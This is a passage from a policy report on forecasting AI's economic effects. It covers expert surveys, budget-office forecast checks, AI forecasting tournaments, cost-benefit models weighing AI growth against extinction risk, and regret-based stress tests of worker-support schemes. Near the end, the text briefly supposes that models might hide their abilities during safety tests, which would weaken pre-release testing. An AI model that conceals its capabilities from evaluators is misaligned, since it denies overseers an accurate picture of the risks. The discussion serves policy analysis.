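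The AI Futures Project also helps collect forecasts for the year ahead. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. One participant, who reviewed the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had somewhat overestimated benchmark results and greatly underestimated revenue. A ministry that raised every AI forecast because experts' forecasts had been too low in 2022 would have overestimated some results in 2025. The revenue error matters more to a treasury than the benchmark error, since sales are more closely related to GDP than test scores are.

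### Economists and AI specialists

Few people have made checkable forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected them from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, superforecasters, and members of the public. Participants first forecast what they expected to happen to the American economy, then what would happen if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid case, AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by that year. The table gives the median forecasts for what participants actually expected and for the rapid case.

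| Forecast for the United States | Economists | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% |

The share of adults working or seeking work was about 62% in early 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office expects it to be about the same around 2050. The economists expect a fall even in their ordinary forecast, mainly because of ageing and AI. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect a drop of seven points. They expect a drop of 2.8 points if AI progress is slow, so Karger and colleagues attribute the other 4.2 points, or roughly 10 million people, to AI.

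The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and moderate progress 47%, but they forecast growth only a little above the 1.9–2.1% that most official and private forecasters expect for the late 2020s. They explained that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that trade wars, ageing and a shortage of power plants could offset some of the gains.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. If that is right, data on how firms reorganise around AI would settle more of the dispute than better capability tests would.

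The sample limits how well these figures represent either profession. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region barely changed the results, but people willing to spend that long forecasting AI may differ from their colleagues in ways that no adjustment can correct. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticised LEAP for making people choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress with no option for "none of these". Karger and colleagues offered the same three choices. Their slow scenario already has AI doing half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, so respondents who expected less than that had no scenario that matched their forecast.

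Both groups gave the same growth forecast for the late 2020s, so data for 2030 will not show which group forecasts more accurately. Their forecasts differ most, at 3.5% and 5.3%, if AI progress is rapid, and those forecasts cannot be tested if progress is slower.

### How a budget office checks itself

Official economic forecasters have a longer record. By law, the OBR must assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares what happened in 2024-25 with forecasts from one, two and five years earlier. The five-year comparison uses three scenarios that the OBR wrote in July 2020, when nobody knew how long the Covid pandemic would last.

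The scenarios differed in how fast the economy recovered. Output regained its earlier peak by early 2021 in the best scenario, by the end of 2022 in the central one and in late 2024 in the worst. Actual output followed a path between the best and central scenarios, as did government borrowing in the first two years. By contrast, the OBR's ordinary forecast from March 2020, which it had finished before it understood the scale of the pandemic, was useless within weeks.

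The scenarios did badly on inflation, which followed the same path in all three. The OBR assumed that the pandemic would weaken both demand and supply and so put little pressure on prices. It expected prices to rise by 7.7% in total by 2024-25, but they rose by 23.8%, as factories struggled to meet demand and Russia's invasion of Ukraine then drove up the cost of energy. The OBR could not have foreseen the war, but it could have varied inflation between the scenarios. Because it didn't, a reader comparing them would have thought that the speed of recovery was the main thing to worry about.

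Borrowing in 2024-25 was nevertheless fairly close to the central scenario, at £152 billion against £116 billion, though this was partly luck. OBR figures show that spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and tax and other receipts were £180 billion higher. Inflation raised both, and most of the two errors cancelled out, so the borrowing total alone makes the scenario look far more accurate about the public finances than it was.

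Later forecasts of borrowing in 2024-25 were worse, even though they were made closer to the year. The OBR expected £85 billion in March 2023 and £87 billion in March 2024. Part of the error came from higher inflation and interest rates, and part came from the government's decision to raise departments' budgets in autumn 2024. The OBR has to assume that ministers will keep to their stated plans, so even a perfect model of the economy would have missed that increase. Forecasts of AI's effects have the same weakness, because a government facing mass lay-offs would change its policy.

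Outside forecasters did better than the OBR on some measures. Two years ahead, the OBR expected inflation of 0.9% in 2024 and the median outside forecaster expected 2.4%. Actual inflation was 2.5%. Outside forecasters were also closer on growth, but their borrowing forecasts missed by as much as the OBR's.

The OBR found that it had been right about the first effects of the energy shock but wrong about the later ones. In March 2022 it assumed that higher wages and other knock-on effects would add 25% to the direct effect of energy prices on inflation. The true figure was closer to 50%, because workers were scarce and could demand higher pay to make up for higher prices. The OBR has since changed that assumption and rewritten its wage equations. Its 2023 forecast also included a scenario in which energy prices fell faster than markets expected, and that scenario was much closer to the outcome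 than the central forecast.

AI forecasts could fail in the same way. Experiments have measured how much time AI saves on a task, but economists have far less evidence on how wages, prices and interest rates would respond. The OBR's scenario for faster productivity growth keeps interest rates unchanged, much as its pandemic scenarios kept inflation unchanged.

### When a scenario has been useful

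A scenario has no probability assigned to it, so its accuracy can't be measured with a Brier score. It can be useful even if it never happens, just as a fire drill is worthwhile in a building that never burns. Scenarios should be judged by whether officials who planned with them made better decisions than they would have made with the baseline alone.

The July 2020 scenarios pass this test for the first two years. A Treasury official who used them to arrange borrowing would have been ready for roughly the right amount, while one who used the March forecast would have planned for far too little. The scenarios fail the test for later years, because an official deciding in 2020 how much inflation-linked debt the government should have would have found no scenario in which such debt became expensive. In 2022-23 interest on it nearly doubled, from £36 billion to £68 billion.

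The test requires a record of what officials decided and why. Without one, people tend to remember the scenario that came closest and forget the others. If a team writes five scenarios, one will nearly always resemble events in some respect. Britain's AI scenarios will probably look accurate in 2030 by that loose standard, whatever happens.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI may also change who does the forecasting. In October 2025, the best human forecasters still had a clear lead on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of AI forecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute extended the trend and estimated that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026.

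In July 2026, slightly earlier than forecast, the institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports.

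Metaculus held four quarterly matches from mid-2024 to mid-2025 to compare professional forecasters with AI directly. A team of professionals beat a team of the best AI systems in all four, though one margin was small enough that it could have been due to chance, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review. Professionals were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026.

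A cup result is weaker evidence because it depends partly on luck and on how many entrants each side has. If ten AI systems and ten people of equal skill compete, an AI will win half the time. The AI company Preseen came third in the spring cup and missed the top five in the summer one. Still, three AI systems finishing in the top five is meaningful evidence.

The best forecasting systems build on ordinary language models. Developers have several models from different companies research a question, search the news repeatedly and debate the answer, then average the results. They also test their systems on past events, which is risky because a model may already know what happened or find it while searching. The Metaculus review gives this as a reason to doubt earlier claims of parity, most of which relied on questions whose answers already existed.

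AI forecasting systems could be valuable to governments because they are cheap. The 15 best AI entrants in an autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 a question. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British company that builds AI forecasters, has already worked for the British government.

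Ministers mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as how many people would find work if the government paid for retraining. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts think the systems have improved since but still trail the best humans. Until the institute has results from a new test it is preparing, a ministry has more reason to trust an AI's forecast of next year's unemployment than its forecast of how a policy would change unemployment.

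### What tournaments cannot test

Most of the evidence on forecasting skill covers periods of weeks or months. All 297 questions in the Metaculus spring tournament (2026) concerned events due by May. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the ForecastBench questions answered so far lean towards the shortest periods and routine data series. Good Judgment has an interest in saying this because it sells human forecasts, but the claim is correct. One well-known study found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is much shorter than the time to 2035.

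Accuracy on short-term questions also does not show whose forecasts of distant dangers to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 answered questions from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. More of the tournament's questions, including some on AI, will have answers in 2030, and a link may appear then.

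Accuracy scores barely distinguish between forecasters who disagree about rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a certain AI disaster at 1% and another at 0.1%. In a year without the disaster, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. If it happens, they are 0.98 and 0.998, though the worst disasters might leave nobody alive to score the forecasts. Waiting does not help much either. The chance of 50 years without a disaster is 61% if the first forecaster is right and 95% if the second is, so such a period would favour the lower estimate by odds of only about 1.6 to 1.

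Governments therefore have to judge these risks in other ways, such as by testing each step that would lead to a disaster. Forecasters can help with the early steps, because a question like "Will an AI agent break into an outside organisation this year?" can be answered within 12 months.

A tournament only covers the questions its organisers thought to ask. A perfect tournament on the OBR's three pandemic scenarios would have produced excellent probabilities for the speed of recovery but none for inflation. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says the most advanced AI forecasters can now write questions as well as answer them. A ministry could use these systems to generate thousands of questions about AI's effects, but someone would still have to pick the few worth a minister's time, which is work horizon scanners already do.

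## How can AI's benefits and dangers be weighed together?

Nobody can say reliably how likely an AI catastrophe is, but governments still have to decide how much economic gain to give up to avoid one. Economists normally weigh such choices with cost-benefit analysis. They put a price on each gain and harm, multiply the uncertain ones by their probability, discount later ones and add everything up.

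Cost-benefit analysis works well for a motorway crash barrier. Engineers know from thousands of accidents roughly how many lives the barrier will save, and American agencies value each life at about $10 million. That figure reflects what people pay to reduce small risks, such as $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. If the barrier turns out to be useless, the government has wasted some money and can choose differently next year.

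Cost-benefit analysis suits AI's economic gains fairly well, because they arrive gradually and mostly as things with prices. It doesn't suit the worst harms at all, because there are no past cases from which to estimate their probability, and no one would survive human extinction to learn from it. The result also depends mostly on the guessed probability. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, about 110 times annual GDP. A 0.1% risk of extinction therefore counts as a loss of $3.4 trillion and a 10% risk as a loss of $340 trillion, and informed people's estimates of the risk differ by at least that much.

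### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has built the best-known model of this choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Society decides how long to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate with AI, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. If the risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is worth 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain from growth, so society should run the AI. At a 2% risk the loss rises to 12%, and society should never start.

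As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to consumption. If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should therefore stop it once v, the value of life relative to consumption, has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people, which is measured by risk aversion, the same number as θ in the interest-rate equation for government debt. If risk aversion is one, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% chance of extinction over that time. If it is two, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has accepted a 4% chance.

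### A one-off version

The arithmetic is easier to follow if everything happens at once. Suppose that AI either makes everyone ten times richer for good or kills everyone. Call today's consumption 1, and give death a value of zero. The value of a year of life, u, then depends on consumption, c, in one of two ways:

Risk aversion of one (logarithmic utility): u = ū + ln c

Risk aversion of two: u = ū − 1/c

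The constant ū represents the value of being alive at all. In both cases, the marginal utility of consumption is 1 at today's level, so a year of life is worth six years' consumption if u(1) = 6. This requires ū = 6 in the logarithmic case, because ln 1 = 0, and ū = 7 in the other, because u(1) = ū − 1.

Society breaks even at the risk δ where the gamble is worth as much as staying put:

(1 − δ) × u(10) = u(1), so δ = 1 − 6 / u(10)

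With logarithmic utility, u(10) = 6 + 2.30 = 8.30, and δ is 28%. With risk aversion of two, u(10) = 7 − 0.1 = 6.9, and δ is 13%.

Both cases start from the same value of life, so the gap comes entirely from how much people enjoy being very rich. With logarithmic utility, every tenfold rise in consumption adds 2.3 to u. With risk aversion of two, u can never exceed 7, and the first tenfold rise provides nine-tenths of the possible gain. The table shows the highest acceptable risk for gains of different sizes, including for risk aversion of three, which Jones also considers.

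| What AI offers | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption doubles | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Consumption rises tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Consumption rises a hundredfold | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited consumption | any risk short of certainty | 14% | 8% |

Jones finds the bottom-left result unappealing, and most economists use values above one, partly for that reason. The acceptable risks also depend on the value of life. If a year of life were worth 12 times consumption instead of six, the acceptable risks for a tenfold gain would fall from 28% to 16% and from 13% to 7%.

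Even the 13% is too high as a guide, because it compares AI with an economy that never grows. In Jones's fuller model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and the gains take time to arrive. The highest acceptable one-off risk is 35% when risk aversion is close to one, 4.9% when it is two and 1.9% when it is three. If the economy without AI did not grow, the 4.9% would rise to about 12%.

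### When AI also lengthens lives

Extra years of life change the answer more than extra money does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and starts with a 1% yearly chance of dying, so a benefit of 1 every year is worth 1 / (0.01 + 0.01), or 50, today. If AI halves the chance of dying, the same benefit is worth 1 / (0.01 + 0.005), or 67, which is a third more. In the one-off version with risk aversion of two, the acceptable risk becomes

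δ = 1 − 6 / (6.9 × 1.33) = 35%

In the fuller model it rises from 4.9% to 29%, because an extra year of life does not lose value the way an extra dollar does. A longer life therefore directly offsets the risk of death.

In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, but there is no evidence yet that AI can do anything close to that. Anyone who accepts a high extinction risk on these grounds is relying much more on medical progress than on GDP. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing, and they would accept less risk.

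### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's first model takes the risk as given. In his later model, from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks what share of GDP people should spend on making it safer. His main case counts only the interests of people alive today.

He uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. The United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, each American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

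What people would pay to remove the whole risk is only part of the answer, because the money might not work. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can eliminate at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The first dollar is worth spending if

effectiveness × willingness to pay > 1

Effectiveness is 0.5 a year, or 5 over ten years. Willingness to pay for removing the avoidable half of the risk is about 0.6 of a year's GDP, after allowing for discounting and for people being ten years older. The product of the two is 3. Some spending is justified when the product is above 1, so it would still be justified if the risk were a little over a third as large. At the baseline values, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

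Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones drew 10 million random combinations, with risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. In 65% of the runs, the best share was at least 1%, which is over $310 billion a year in the United States. In 33%, it was zero, because the risk was too low or spending did too little to reduce it. If people also care about one future generation as large as today's population, the average rises to 18.4%.

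The effectiveness of safety spending is the weakest input. Jones assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk smoothly, with slowly diminishing returns. But a government that tried to spend 8% of GDP on AI safety next year would run out of qualified researchers almost at once and would probably get little for most of the money. This objection weakens any particular figure more than it weakens the case for spending more than governments do now. Shulman and Thornley likewise conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without appealing to the distant future.

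### Adopting slowly while learning

Society can also wait and see how harmful AI turns out to be. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch to AI one industry at a time. In the model, AI makes output grow faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks that disrupt production. Some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back.

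An industry should switch when the extra output this year is larger than the expected loss:

extra output > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck with AI

μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is how fast it would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry cannot go back. In the example that Acemoglu and Lensman give, these are 20%, 5% a year and 50%, so the yearly chance of being trapped starts at 0.5%. Every quiet year is mildly good news. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls from 20% to 8%, and after 40 years to 3%. Industries therefore adopt gradually, starting with those that would do least harm, and full adoption takes about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to growth.

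If AI adds 1.8 points to growth, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years. Under the condition above, the least harmful industries switch after about 9 years instead of 18, since they have more to gain, but the most harmful ones, where damage would be five times output, switch after about 59 years instead of 43. The most harmful industries wait longer because a more capable AI does more damage when misused, and because faster growth puts most of the gains far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up little. This result depends on damage rising with AI's abilities and exceeding the industry's output. If damages are small, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

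Firms left to themselves would adopt AI too early, because they don't pay for all the harm they cause. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, for instance if a social media company profits from disinformation. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing AI use by industry or, where that is impractical, keeping AI out of the industries where it is most dangerous until the risk looks low.

They assume that society learns about AI's harms at the same speed however many industries use it, though they call this a simplification and mention the alternative. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, takes the opposite view. If regulators discover harms only when people use AI, slow adoption delays the discovery as well as the gains. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption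 to education and the replacement of workers as examples, none of which a laboratory can measure well.

The right view depends on the harm. A school can stop using a chatbot that makes pupils lazier, so a trial in some schools can show its effects at little risk. If a model helps someone make a virus, withdrawing the model won't undo the harm, but controlled tests can reveal part of that danger before release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a rule that covers both cases. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to approve the system or withdraw it. A tax can't achieve the same result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them expects.

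### Guesses, delay and rivals

Critics can fairly say that the probabilities in all these models are guesses. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", yet he recommends 40 years of AI at 1% and none at 2%. The effectiveness of safety research is just as uncertain, and nobody has measured it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe at about 1% and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In its scenario, the final model is 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. That takes at least 17 months, even if developers devote all their computing power to it, and they have 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the paper assumes, the regulator could not keep both promises.

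Delaying AI also harms people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will die of something. Counting only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives depends heavily on how much AI would improve medicine. As a rough calculation, about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI halved that number, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. The delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. If AI reduced deaths by only 1%, a cut of 0.008 points would be enough. Bostrom notes in the online version of *Optimal Timing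 for Superintelligence* that he has left out the case for minimising extinction risk for its own sake, which would favour more caution.

*‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Jones's model to cover pauses. Its author corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and the new results include cases where some pause is the best choice.

One country's restraint may achieve little if others continue. Jones said in an interview (Gilson, 2026) that AI laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because it expects the others to race anyway and may think itself the safest of them. Governments have the same problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops, because much of its progress comes from copying. The leader therefore has some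 time to spend on safety, but not much. Some national rules raise the global risk in this scenario, because they slow the leader at the stage when AI is most capable and a less careful rival can catch up.

An agreement between the two countries can work if each can detect cheating in time to respond. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret restart would reach the frontier. Under Gan's assumptions, the countries can sustain an agreement for about 19 months. They could sustain it for 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, and could not start one if it cost twice as much. These figures come from an invented scenario and are not a forecast, but they suggest that spending on better inspection could give safety research more time.

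### Safety as a condition of economic gain

Most of AI's harms are much smaller than extinction, and they affect output directly. Suppose that AI adds a further 0.2% to Britain's GDP each year, as the OBR expects, and that extra cyberattacks cost businesses a constant 0.1% of GDP a year. The attacks would cancel half of the gain in the first year but only a twentieth in the tenth, when AI has added 2%. If the losses instead grew by 0.1% of GDP each year, because attackers adopted AI at the same pace as everybody else, they would cancel half of the gain every year. A finance ministry therefore needs to know whether cyber losses are growing, as well as how large they are.

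Safety failures also slow adoption. Barhoumi and colleagues report that firms put off using AI because of doubts about reliability, a lack of trust and uncertainty about regulation. In the standard productivity formula, the gain is proportional to adoption. If a serious incident meant that 30% of firms used AI in ten years instead of 40%, a quarter of the gain would be lost, even if the incident caused no direct economic losses.

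The same arithmetic can justify safeguards on economic grounds alone. If requiring independent testing uses up 10% of what AI saves on each task, but makes hospitals and banks confident enough to raise adoption from 30% to 40%, the total gain becomes 0.9 × 40/30, or 1.2 times as large. A safeguard that uses up 10% of the saving pays for itself if it raises adoption by more than a ninth, for example from 30% to 33.4%.

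Badly designed safeguards can slow the adoption of AI instead of speeding it up. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that complicated rules may favour dominant firms, which can more easily afford to comply, and that this would leave smaller firms paying more for AI. Governments could learn which effect a given rule has by introducing it in one industry before others.

### Break-even probabilities

An analyst who has to advise a minister next month can't settle these disputes, but she can avoid hiding them inside one expected value by working out a break-even probability, like the 12.5% chance of mass job losses above which the retraining scheme paid for itself. Gan similarly reports catastrophe risk and the loss to customers as separate figures. In his scenario, one cautious plan cuts the risk from 75% to 8% but gives up 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and he leaves the reader to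 decide whether that is worthwhile.

For example, suppose the US government is considering requiring independent tests of the most capable models before their release, and the tests would delay AI's effects on the economy by three months. Official estimates of AI's contribution to annual productivity growth range from about 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. A three-month delay would lower output by a quarter of a year's gain, or 0.025% to 0.2% of GDP. That is $8 billion to $62 billion a year, or roughly $80 billion to $620 billion over ten years.

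The analyst then divides the cost by the size of each harm. The result is how much the rule must reduce the chance of that harm over the decade to pay for itself. She also has to assume what share of cases the tests would prevent, and in the last column of the table, she assumes one in ten.

| Harm | Loss | Cut in probability needed | Probability without the rule must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on major infrastructure | $1 trillion | 8 to 62 points | 80%, or impossible at the higher cost |
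| Pandemic as deadly to Americans as Covid (1.3 million deaths) | $13 trillion | 0.6 to 5 points | 6% to 48% |
| Extinction, counting only Americans now alive | $3,400 trillion | 0.002 to 0.02 points | 0.02% to 0.2% |

The rule would rarely be worth its cost if it prevented only cyberattacks. A minister who put the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 10% would support the rule if she expected small gains from AI, but would hesitate if she expected large ones. If she put the chance of extinction above 0.2%, she would support it in either case. Because the benefits add up, a rule that prevents some of each harm can be worthwhile at lower probabilities than the table gives.

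The stakes in the extinction row are so large that even a tiny probability can justify almost any precaution, and nobody can tell a 0.02% chance from a 0.002% one. The analyst should therefore show the minister the result with and without that row, beside the range of probabilities that informed people give. In a survey that Jones cites, the median estimate among more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Many economists and forecasters would give much lower estimates.

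The assumption that tests prevent one case in ten matters as much as the probabilities. If foreign developers ignored the rule, or models hid their abilities during tests, the tests might prevent only one case in a hundred. Every figure in the last column would then be ten times higher, and the threshold for extinction would rise to between 0.2% and 2%. Governments can gather evidence on this assumption, for instance by planting known dangerous abilities in models and counting how many the testers find.

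## How does foresight shape policy when AI changes within months?

Foresight can shape policy only while its evidence is current. The Government Office for Science gathered evidence on frontier AI between April and September 2023, and wrote the UK's first AI scenarios for the summit that November. The finished report is dated January 2024 and includes a warning that parts of it might soon be out of date. But the office did not publish it until April 2025, and replaced it in June 2026.

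A short formula shows how much a steadily doubling measure of AI grows during a delay:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

A measure that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold.

| Delay | Months | Growth if doubling every 7 months | Growth if doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of evidence-gathering to publication | 19 | 7-fold | 27-fold |
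| Two years | 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| End of evidence-gathering to replacement | 33 | 26-fold | about 300-fold |

The 2026 edition still gives seven months as the doubling time for the length of task that AI can do. But the Government Office for Science also quotes METR's figures of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, and part of the rise came from short tasks that differ little in difficulty for AI. Even so, an official who relied on the seven-month figure would probably underestimate how fast AI is improving.

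A scenario's estimates of how widely AI is used go out of date more slowly than its estimates of what AI can do. American firms' use of AI grew by about two-thirds in the year to September 2025. At that pace it would little more than double in 19 months, so a late report can be badly wrong about AI's abilities and still roughly right about its use. The 2026 scenarios focus on outcomes in 2030, such as which mental tasks people still do better than AI, because details about particular models go out of date fastest.

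### Testing a policy against several futures

Officials can stress-test a policy against scenarios without deciding which one to believe. For each scenario, the office suggests asking what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what officials would need to start, stop or change now.

Officials at Britain's health department examined how three AI scenarios would affect the health system, the care system, patients, staff and equality. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry to check whether the scenarios were credible. Because the officials took advanced AI as a given, they could not use the exercise to identify policies that would waste money if AI fell short of expectations.

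A simplified stress test of support for workers might compare three options. "Insurance only" keeps unemployment insurance tied to recent employment. "Transfers now" builds and runs a system that can grow quickly and pay anyone who loses income. "Transfers on a trigger" prepares the same system but starts payments only when an agreed indicator crosses a threshold.

The table shows each option's net benefit in three of the UK scenarios, in billions of pounds over five years. All the figures are invented.

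| Option | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance only | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Transfers now | 2 | 12 | 40 |
| Transfers on a trigger | 8 | 14 | 34 |

A large transfer system goes mostly unused in the Slow Burn scenario. In Open Frontier, payments that start and stop with the layoffs give the best value. Unemployment insurance does little in Transformation Economy, because many of the people who lose their jobs exhaust it or were never covered. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that the American system was designed to replace income temporarily, not to support workers through a structural change in the economy.

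Regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same scenario. In the Transformation Economy scenario, for example, "Insurance only" gives 5 and the best option gives 40, so the regret of "Insurance only" is 35.

| Option | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Transformation Economy | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance only | 0 | 6 | 35 | 35 |
| Transfers now | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
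| Transfers on a trigger | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Officials who want to minimize their worst-case regret would choose "Transfers on a trigger". Choosing by worst-case regret requires no probabilities, which is its main attraction when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI.

### When the smallest worst regret misleads

Ignoring probabilities is also the rule's main weakness. If only Slow Burn and Transformation Economy were possible, "Insurance only" would have the best average outcome when Transformation Economy had less than a 6.5% chance, "Transfers now" when it had more than a 50% chance, and the trigger in between. A minister who is 99% sure of Slow Burn should therefore keep the present system, but under the rule she would still prepare the new one.

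The answer also depends on who chooses the scenarios. If officials added Take-Off, where more people lose their jobs, the payoffs might be 5 for insurance, 90 for transfers now and 78 for transfers on a trigger. The trigger's worst regret would rise to 12, and "Transfers now" would become the best choice, with a worst regret of 8. Adding the scenario would change the choice without anyone having to argue that Take-Off was likely.

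Adding an option that officials reject can still change which policy they choose. Suppose a campaigner proposes a payment to every adult, with payoffs of −40 in Slow Burn, −20 in Open Frontier and 43 in Transformation Economy. Its worst regret is 50, so officials reject it. But it raises the best available payoff in Transformation Economy from 40 to 43, which raises the trigger's worst regret from 6 to 9. The worst regret of "Transfers now" stays at 8, so officials choose it instead of the trigger.

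The table is still useful despite these problems, because officials can rerun it with different scenarios, options and payoffs. An option that repeatedly comes out best is a safer choice than one that does so only once. The 2023 edition of the UK scenarios similarly named some "low regret" areas, including AI skills and stronger international collaboration. These are sensible, but so broad that it is hard to imagine a scenario that would count against them. A stress test is more helpful when it compares specific schemes with specific costs.

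In this example, the trigger's advantage also depends on how quickly payments start. If each month without payments costs £2 billion in Transformation Economy, the regret of 6 corresponds to a three-month delay. If the delay exceeds four months, "Transfers now" has the smaller worst-case regret.

### What makes a trigger work

A usable trigger has an indicator, a threshold, an office that decides whether the indicator has crossed it, and an action prepared in advance. Britain has a simple one for inflation. If inflation moves more than one percentage point from its 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do about it.

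Unemployment insurance is partly automatic too, since spending on it rises when people lose jobs and claim benefits. Economists call such programmes automatic stabilisers because they support household spending in a recession without a new law. Since 1970 the American Extended Benefits programme has also added weeks of payments when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) points out that the triggers for these extra weeks can take effect late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly added emergency extensions. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* counts five such extensions in 40 years, ranging from 6 to 53 weeks.

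In *Unemployment insurance and macroeconomic stabilization*, the economists Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose more generous triggers for unemployment benefits, which would last up to 60 weeks when a state's unemployment rate passes 9% and up to 73 weeks when it passes 10%.

In a 2022 paper, Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber tested rules that automatically extend unemployment benefits in a recession by simulating workers' weekly job histories, state by state. Common proposals would have cost almost no more than what Congress eventually approved. However, triggers that take effect at the very start of a recession extend benefits while the labour market is still fairly healthy. In the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions, Congress provided about as many extra weeks as the proposed triggers would have, but concentrated them more in the weakest labour markets.

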